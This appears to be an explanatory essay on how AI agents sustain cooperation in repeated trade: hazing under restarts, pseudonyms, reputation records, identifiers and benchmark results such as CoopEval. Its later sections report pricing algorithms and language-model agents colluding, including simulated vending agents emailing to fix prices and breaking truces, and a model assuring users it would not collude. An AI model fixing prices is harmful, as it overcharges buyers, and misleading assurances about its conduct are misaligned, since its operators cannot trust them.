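An agent can escape punishment by leaving, even if nobody loses a record. A supplier's agent that has cheated one retailer can move to a retailer that has never heard of it, and if retailers exchange warnings, it can come back under a new name. Either move is a restart, in which one partnership ends and another begins with a partner who knows nothing of the first.

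Suppose every retailer's agent plays grim trigger, and a supplier that loses one retailer can find another by the next month. Here δ is the weight of the supplier's next deal, whether with the same retailer or a new one. At δ = 0.9, a supplier that always delivers full quality earns 30 points in total. A supplier that cheats each retailer once and moves on gets 5 points every month, or 50 in total. The cheated retailers' agents would defect forever, but the supplier avoids this punishment by never dealing with them again. Greater patience doesn't help, because a more patient supplier also gives more weight to what it will gain by cheating later retailers.

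In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) call such players serial defectors. They think AI agents such as trading bots may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can.

### A costly start

One solution is to start every new partnership with a hazing period of a few low-payoff deals, after which the agents cooperate indefinitely. All agents follow this same sequence and leave if a partner departs from it. Leaving is the harshest punishment available, because a cheat could escape anything worse by leaving. An agent accepts the hazing for the sake of the cooperation that follows, and it doesn't cheat later because it would have to go through the hazing again with a new partner.

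In the running example, the agents can haze each other by both defecting in their first deal. At δ = 0.9, an honest supplier then earns 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.0 points. A serial cheat gets 1 in the first deal and 5 in the second, then starts again elsewhere, earning (1 + 0.9 × 5)/(1 − 0.9²) = 28.9. Cheating still earns more, so one deal of hazing isn't enough to deter it.

With two hazing deals, an honest agent earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 26.2, and a serial cheater earns (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5)/(1 − 0.9³) = 22.0.

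More generally, a cheat gains T − R and then has to repeat h hazing deals, each of which loses it R − P. Honesty pays if:

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^h) ≥ T − R

| Hazing deals | Honest total at δ = 0.9 | Serial cheat's total at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | None |
| 1 | 28.0 | 28.9 | None |
| 2 | 26.2 | 22.0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 0.54 |

As the hazing gets longer, the lowest δ approaches 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger, because endless hazing is the same as endless mutual defection.

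The fall from 30 to 26.2 is the price of anonymity. Every honest firm loses those 3.8 points, even if nobody ever cheats.

The firms can reduce this loss by replacing some of the initial defection with modest cooperation. In Berker and Conitzer's main example, each player gets 4 points per round from mutual defection, 5 from a modest form of cooperation and 8 from full cooperation. Starting with two rounds of mutual defection would deter very patient players from cheating, but each player would lose 8 points compared with full cooperation. One round of mutual defection followed by one of modest cooperation also deters cheating, and each player loses only 7.

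The buyer and supplier could start with one honest order at a quarter of the usual size, with every payoff scaled down to match. An honest supplier then earns 0.75 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.75 points, and a serial cheat that waits for the first full-size order earns 27.63. The difference is only just enough to deter cheating, but starting this way cuts the loss from 3.8 points to 2.25.

Two honest agents that have just met would both prefer to skip the hazing. At δ = 0.9, a single pair can safely skip it if everyone else keeps to the convention. An agent that cheated in the first deal would get 5 points and then face the hazing elsewhere, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 26.2 = 28.6, which is less than the 30 from honest dealing. But if every pair skips the hazing, an agent can again earn 50 by cheating one partner after another. The convention may therefore need outside support, such as a marketplace rule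 that limits the size of first orders.

### When the two sides differ

Berker and Conitzer assume that both players have the same payoffs and make the same moves. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) drops both assumptions and also lets either player leave after any round, even if nobody has cheated.

This freedom can break up arrangements that would work between fixed partners. Suppose the two firms alternate between the large and small orders from the earlier example. A large order gives the supplier 4 points and the buyer 1, while a small order gives each of them 2. If partnerships start with a large order, the supplier's agent can leave after the first deal and start again with another buyer, getting 4 points every time instead of an average of 3. If they start with a small order, the buyer's agent can do the same with suppliers and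 get 2 points instead of an average of 1.5. Taking turns therefore fails without some hazing, whichever order comes first.

The hazing with the smallest combined loss may also treat the players unequally. In one of Fleischmann and colleagues' games, each player earns 99 points from full cooperation. One round of hazing is enough to protect that cooperation, and the option with the smallest combined loss gives one player 5 points and the other 50, so they lose 94 and 49. With mutual defection, each would lose 99. A pair that wants to minimise its combined loss therefore has to decide which player loses more.

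Finding the hazing sequence in which players give up the least payoff is NP-hard, even when the players are identical. Berker and Conitzer give algorithms that solve the identical-player case efficiently in practice. Fleischmann and colleagues give an algorithm for unequal players when the aim is to reach the largest combined payoff.

### The start that a market learns

An efficient hazing period is useful only if agents come to adopt it. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied which plans spread through a large population when agents imitate more successful ones. Each agent follows a fixed plan of m moves, then repeats the last move indefinitely. A pair starts again whenever the two agents' moves differ.

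With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, every stable cooperative plan starts with at least two defections. If the plans have three moves and δ is 0.9, the formulas imply that 59 per cent of random starting mixes lead to two defections followed by cooperation, and 41 per cent lead to permanent defection. With seven moves, at most 13 per cent lead to permanent defection. That share shrinks towards zero as plans get longer and agents become more patient.

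But the population usually doesn't learn the most efficient plan. With seven moves and very patient agents, there are 16 stable cooperative plans, which differ in how much further defection follows the first two deals. Russell and colleagues simulated 100,000 starting mixes and found that the plans with longer hazing periods were the ones that the most mixes led to. An agent that cooperates in the third deal gets nothing if its partner is still defecting, and then has to start again. While such partners are common, an agent does better to wait. As the number of possible plans grew, a smaller share of starting mixes led to the most efficient one.

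Agents in a market could therefore end up distrusting newcomers more than necessary. The market's operator could try to prevent this by publishing a standard opening, such as the quarter-size trial order, before agents learn a worse one.

Partnerships also end for innocent reasons, such as a retailer dropping a product. Suppose this happens after one deal in ten, and each firm must then complete two hazing deals with a new partner. At δ = 0.9, an honest supplier's total falls from 26.2 to 23.1. Russell and colleagues show that, with these payoffs, sufficiently patient agents can still sustain cooperation if fewer than half of deals end in an accidental restart. But the share of starting mixes that lead to permanent defection no longer approaches zero as plans get longer.

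### What a new name should cost

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled players who meet at random and can see each other's reputations, but can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than this arrangement does.

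Dues can waste less than mutual hazing. If a new supplier delivers full quality and an established retailer's agent invents deductions, the supplier gets 0 and the retailer gets 5. Together they lose only 1 point compared with full cooperation, whereas they lose 4 when both defect. But a retailer that can choose its suppliers would then rather keep switching to newcomers than stay with one supplier. Friedman and Resnick's model rules this out by matching partners at random.

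They also considered an entry fee for each new name. In the running example, if retailers share their records, a cheat that wants to keep trading needs a new name. At δ = 0.9, a fee of 2.3 points payable the following month is worth about 2.07 points today, slightly more than the 2 the cheat gains. Retailers could then trust newcomers from the first deal. But the fee also keeps out honest firms that expect to earn too little to cover it.

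Another option is to give each participant a free name that it cannot replace. Friedman and Resnick describe how an intermediary could use encryption to issue each participant a single name for a given market without being able to tell which name belongs to whom. A firm that cheated would keep its bad record in that market, but honest firms could still trade anonymously.

### Punishment by the rest of the market

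Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that punishment can work even if agents can't recognise each other. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against everyone it meets. Its partners do the same, so defection spreads through the market until it reaches the original cheat. Changing its name doesn't protect the cheat, because the agents punish whoever they meet.

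However, an agent that has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting too would hasten the collapse of a market that still benefits it. Kandori's result therefore required the payoff from cooperating with a defector to be low enough. Ellison used a shared random signal to end punishments, and the same signal can make them mild enough that agents will carry them out whatever the payoffs. Without such a mechanism, one misread shipment could end cooperation between firms that had nothing to do with it.

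Contagion is also too slow for a large market. At δ = 0.9, punishment deters cheating in the running example only if it starts within six deals. If each agent makes one deal per round, the number of defecting agents can at most double each round, so at most 64 agents are defecting six rounds after the first offence. In a market of thousands of firms, a serial cheat would hardly ever meet one of them.

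Records can bring punishment much sooner. If the next retailer can see that a supplier cheated the previous one, it can punish the supplier immediately, and firms that weren't involved can go on cooperating.

### What a record must show

A list of an agent's past moves isn't enough to judge it by, because a justified punishment and a fresh offence look the same. Suppose a retailer's agent meets a supplier known to cheat. The agent gets 1 point instead of 0 if it invents deductions. But if its record shows only that it defected, later suppliers will take it for a cheat and defect against it. At δ = 0.9, losing 2 points in every later deal adds up to a discounted loss of 18 points for the retailer. The agent would do better to pay the cheating supplier in full, so the threat meant to deter cheating isn't credible.

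Tewolde and colleagues solve this problem with a rule called standing, which they trace to Robert Sugden's work in 1986. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. A retailer that punishes a cheat therefore keeps its good standing. Under some stricter rules, cooperating with a known defector also hurts an agent's reputation.

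To apply the standing rule, an agent has to know who took part in each deal, what both sides did, and what standing each had at the time. A partner's standing depends on its earlier deals and on the standing of its partners in those deals, so the required history keeps growing. The market could instead store each agent's current standing and update it after every deal. Someone would then have to judge whether a shipment was substandard, and the other firms would have to trust that judgement.

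Tewolde and colleagues define standing so that an agent that loses it can never regain it. A market where inspectors sometimes make mistakes would need a way for agents to regain standing, such as through a fixed number of low-payoff deals.

### Identifiers that last

A record of this kind protects retailers only if the manufacturer can't discard it. Chan and colleagues have proposed giving instances of AI systems identifiers that let other parties look up information about them. To deter cheating, the identifier would also have to show which principal the instance acts for. Otherwise the manufacturer could escape a bad record by starting a new instance or switching to another model.

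With a lasting identifier and shared records, the two firms could cooperate from the first deal and avoid the 3.8-point loss from hazing. The threat of punishment also becomes stronger than grim trigger between two partners, because a cheater loses the trust of every retailer that reads the record.

It also matters whether the identifier refers to a model, a company or a principal. If retailers attached a reputation to the model, one dishonest manufacturer would damage the reputation of every other firm that used it, and would bear only part of the harm. If they attached it to a registered company, a manufacturer could set up a new company after each fraud. The identifier therefore works best if a principal can hold only one in each market, or if each new one costs more than the principal gains by cheating once. A principal also shouldn't be able to sell an identifier with a good reputation,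 because the buyer could use it to cheat.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark compares repeated dealing and reputation with two mechanisms that don't rely on later punishment. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The six models played each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In the repetition and reputation settings, δ was 0.8 and the models saw up to three past rounds.

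In the reputation settings, players changed partners at random after every round. In the simpler version, they saw their new partner's recent deals. In the fuller version, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done in their own deals, and so on.

A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player that delegates its move to it. In the running example, the mediator could announce that it will deliver full quality and pay in full if both agents delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the buyer's agent delegates, the supplier's agent gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If the buyer's agent stays out, the supplier's agent does at least as well by delegating as by choosing its own move. The two agents can therefore cooperate in a single deal, as long as both firms trust the mediator to ship the goods and pay the invoice.

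A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose any agent that defects has to pay the other side 3 points. Cheating an honest partner then earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. An honest agent that meets a cheat gets 0 + 3 = 3, and two cheats still get 1 each because their payments cancel out. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 points would be enough if someone can verify the breach and collect it.

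In the experiment, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all the players voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to use the winner. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on the same scale as before, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for success |
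|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's deals only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' deals | 0.23 | – |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favoured models that could cooperate reliably with each other. The models didn't learn, so the near-perfect scores depend on users abandoning the weaker ones. The researchers couldn't do the same for reputation, because a player's results there depend on a changing series of partners.

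The average for repetition combines very different results from four games. Average payoffs covered 77 per cent of the distance from universal defection to universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 89 per cent in the trust game, but about a third in the other two. The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple and well known, so a high score in it may be weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar trade.

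Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was often enough for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. Mediators were less effective in the mixed population because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

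A high average doesn't guarantee that every principal benefits. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than universal cooperation would yield, because contracts transfer points between players. Claude averaged only 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. A firm that lets its agent sign contracts should check who pays whom, as well as whether the contract makes cooperation stable.

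The evidence that the models were insensitive to δ under repetition comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates. The average payoff was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. But the cooperation threshold in this game is δ = 0.5, so cooperation could be an equilibrium at all three values. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the same models would respond if δ fell below the threshold.

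Under the simpler reputation system, the average fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32 as δ rose. One would expect the opposite, since a reputation is worth more when more deals follow.

Average payoffs were lower with the fuller records in all four games, and fell most in the trust game, even though agents need such records to recognise a justified punishment. The models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

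### A market that gossips

Reputation worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where agents wrote public messages about each other. In its main experiment, nine agents played a game in which a donor could give up 1 point so that its partner gained 5. The two then switched roles and met new partners, and no pair met twice. After each choice, the recipient could praise, criticise, mock or complain about the donor, or describe the donor's choice neutrally. Every agent could read all earlier messages.

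A donor that gives loses 1 point now and can expect 5 in the next round, when it becomes the recipient. If the others punish known defectors forever, giving is worthwhile as long as 5δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.2. Without public messages, a new partner can't know what the donor did, so self-interested agents should never give.

The researchers tested eight models with δ set at 0.99. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

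| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, with gossip | Known length, with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |

The first four models listed, which the researchers class as reasoning models, followed the theory closely. They cooperated when gossip made it worthwhile and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini cooperated nearly as often when it knew the game would end as when it didn't, so gossip may have made it more generous in general but not more strategic.

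The researchers also compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, of which only 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.2. Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. This doesn't contradict CoopEval's finding that the discount factor made little difference under repetition, since CoopEval tested only values above the threshold.

Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents were dishonest. When the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, most models still earned more than the two attackers. The agents could compare public messages with their own experience. A manufacturer that runs several agents under different names could try the same thing, and would be more likely to succeed if it controlled a large share of the messages.

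### Why reputation worked in one experiment and not the other

Donors in the gossip experiment had far more to gain from a good reputation than players in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, though cooperation could be an equilibrium in both. In the gossip experiment, a donor gave up a fifth of what the recipient gained, and δ was 0.99. In CoopEval, a player who cooperated gave up half of what the partner gained, and δ was 0.8.

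The agents also received different information. CoopEval's models saw up to three rounds of moves under neutral labels and had to work out who had behaved badly. The gossiping agents had a full log of messages, many of which stated a judgement. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even when told this, several models did worse than with written gossip. So at least part of the benefit came from a shared understanding of what the record meant.

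The prompts in the gossip experiment further helped the agents by describing each one as far-sighted and warning donors that the recipient's message would stay on record and might affect how others treated them. CoopEval also told its models to maximise their total points, but left them to work out the value of a reputation. Under CoopEval's reputation systems, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in their written reasoning 58 per cent of the time.

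Finally, agents in the gossip experiment's main tests dealt with others running on the same model, which probably judged behaviour in similar ways. CoopEval mixed models that differed in how readily they cooperated, and a few frequent defectors could damage the records of the agents that met them. A real market of buyers and suppliers would probably mix models, as CoopEval did, but could adopt written reviews. Neither experiment's main results cover that combination.

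## When restraint between sellers' agents harms buyers

So far, restraint between two agents has benefited both firms and hurt nobody else, but it can also harm outsiders. Suppose two manufacturers sell the same product to the same retailers, and each leaves its pricing to an agent. The agents cooperate by both charging a high price, and an agent defects by undercutting the other. When the agents cooperate, the retailers pay more, although they aren't players in the game between the sellers.

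### Two sellers and a high price

The product costs £10 a unit to make. Together, the retailers buy 100 units a month at any price up to £16. They choose the cheaper seller, or buy half from each if the prices are equal. Prices are in whole pounds.

| Prices | Sellers' monthly profits | Retailers' monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £16, as a monopolist would | £300 each | £1,600 |
| One undercuts at £15 | £500 and nothing | £1,500 |
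| Both charge £12 | £100 each | £1,200 |

Competition stops at £12 because an agent that cut its price to £11 would sell all 100 units at a profit of £1 each, and so earn the same £100 it earns at £12.

In hundreds of pounds, these payoffs are the same as in the running example, so grim trigger can sustain the high price if δ is at least 0.5. There, the combined payoff rises from 2 to 6 when the supplier's agent delivers full quality and the buyer's agent pays in full. But when two sellers' agents hold the price at £16, the £400 a month that the sellers gain comes entirely from the retailers. If the retailers bought fewer units at the higher price, they would lose more than the sellers gained.

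Extra sellers make collusion harder. With n sellers, each earns only £600/n at the high price, while an agent that undercuts still earns £500. With three or more sellers, competition brings the price down to £11, because an agent could gain by undercutting £12, and the cooperation threshold is then (500 − 600/n)/(500 − 100/n).

Slow detection has the same effect. An agent that loses sales may need months to tell a rival's secret discount from weak demand.

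| Sellers | Lowest δ if rivals react after one month | Lowest δ if they react after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing software could learn this kind of restraint by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. After every round, the algorithm updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

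new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate. They started with no information about the market, had no instruction to collude and couldn't communicate.

The two sellers offered similar but not identical products, so undercutting won only some of the rival's customers. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it had 3,375 estimates to learn. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the profit gain:

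(average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of learning settings, the gain was between 70 and 90 per cent.

High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly. In an earlier study, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning algorithms restricted their output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Such algorithms can't be deterring each other, since they can't respond to a rival's past moves and the prospect of punishment doesn't affect their choices.

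Calvano and colleagues therefore let the algorithms settle on their prices and then forced one to undercut the other for one round. The rival cut its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. The punishment made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a drift back to the usual price. None of the algorithms learned grim trigger, which punishes undercutting permanently, because their own random experiments would have set it off.

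Lowering δ reduced the profit gain smoothly, from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at a δ of 0.35. Much of that 16 per cent may not come from collusion, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would produce a gain of about 12 per cent. The threshold for grim trigger in this market is a δ of about 0.40, so collusion had almost disappeared by the point where it should in theory. The gain rose slightly when δ fell further, which the researchers attribute to δ also affecting how quickly the algorithms update their estimates. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also earned little more than competitive profits.

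Given these tests, poor learning is unlikely to explain most of the gain. In the main setting, only about half the sessions ended in an exact equilibrium, but an algorithm could have raised its payoff by an average of just 0.2 per cent by switching to its best reply.

Another objection is that real markets are less orderly. The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four, a slower decline than the researchers expected from experiments on people. Moderate random changes in demand lowered the gain only from 85 to 80 per cent. Collusion weakened most when one seller entered and left the market at random, which brought the gain below 60 per cent and often made undercutting profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested these complications one at a time, so their results don't show what would happen in a market with several at once.

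The most serious practical objection is that the algorithms take a long time to train. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at one round every five minutes. Prices started to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first. But when the researchers gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

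### Language models that fear price wars

A language model can set prices without any such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers didn't tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

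The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. They ran each prompt 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, in units where the product costs 1 to make.

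The agents' written plans suggested one reason. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and a classifier judged that 221 of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average after the sentence about avoiding price wars and fell by 0.038 after the one about undercutting. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why they moved prices in opposite directions.

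The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker. Under the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's next price was only about 0.01 lower, and its estimated reductions over all later rounds total about 0.02. Near the monopoly price, an agent that undercut by 0.10 for one round would lose less than a quarter of its gain to its rival's response. These estimates come from ordinary play, and a deliberate, larger cut might provoke a stronger response. Still, the agents may be keeping prices high to avoid a price war that their rivals wouldn't start.

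Telling the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit barely changed the average price, which was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the otherwise similar second prompt. The agents also mentioned price wars more often in their plans. This result doesn't clearly contradict the theory, since an agent with a δ of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit.

A sharper difference in patience did matter in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where one language-model agent aimed for long-run profit and the other only for immediate profit. The patient agent settled on a price of $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80. This result fits the condition that both sides must reach the threshold.

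GPT-5.2 still raised prices when Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with it in February 2026, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Agents can also divide a market instead of raising a shared price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms with persistent memory came to specialise in different products without communicating.

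A firm may not know that its agent is doing this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion by helping to set prices, it answered that it would not. Several honest sellers could each believe this answer and end up overcharging their customers.

### When the sellers can write to each other

Agents that can message each other propose cartels openly. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which several models manage competing vending machines at the same location for a year and can email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel in the simulation and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

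In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed. They emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed adds that the agents knew their competitors were AI systems but not which models.

According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol then proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. If customers always chose the cheapest machine, Sol would have sold three times as many bottles at one cent less each, almost tripling its profit until the others reacted.

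Opus 5 was a worse offender than Sol. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal, but later moved towards similar schemes.

Models differ in how often they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. The trend reversed with Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8 (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). Twelve runs per model are too few to measure the gap precisely. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

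Sellers' agents have also openly proposed coordinating prices outside the vending machine setting. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* quotes messages in which sellers' agents running on DeepSeek R1 suggested minimum asking prices to each other and warned against undercutting.

Messages clearly help agents reach an agreement, but the broken truces suggest that they do less to make agents keep it. The GPT-4 agents kept prices high for hundreds of rounds without communicating, but the two set-ups differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the lack of messages. The vending simulation, for example, lasts a fixed year and ranks agents by their final bank balance, so an agent that knows this has less reason to keep a truce as the end of the year approaches.

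### Who bears the cost

A manufacturer has no reason to object when its agent keeps prices high. Giving manufacturers better control over their agents therefore doesn't protect the retailers, and may harm them if it helps each agent pursue its manufacturer's long-run profit. Competition policy may not protect the retailers either, because it typically targets only explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note.

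Measures that support honest trade can also support collusion. When agents expect to interact for longer, a supplier's agent has a reason to deliver full quality, but two sellers' agents also have a reason not to undercut each other. Complete records let a retailer identify a supplier that cheated, but if they include prices, they also let a cartel identify a member that offered a discount. On Amazon, sellers can already look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query.

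Dealing less often would weaken both kinds of restraint. If the retailers replaced monthly orders with a single yearly one, δ would fall from 0.94 to 0.45, given the interest rate and risk of parting used earlier. If the same figures applied to the rivalry between the two sellers, their agents could no longer sustain the £16 price. But a supplier's agent would also no longer have enough reason to deliver full quality.

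Retailers could do better by sharing inspection results with each other while keeping the prices they pay secret from rival sellers. Sellers would then take longer to detect a rival's discounts, which would make collusion harder without changing the threshold for honest delivery. Secrecy helps less when there are only two sellers and demand is steady, since a seller that suddenly loses all its orders can guess that its rival cut its price.
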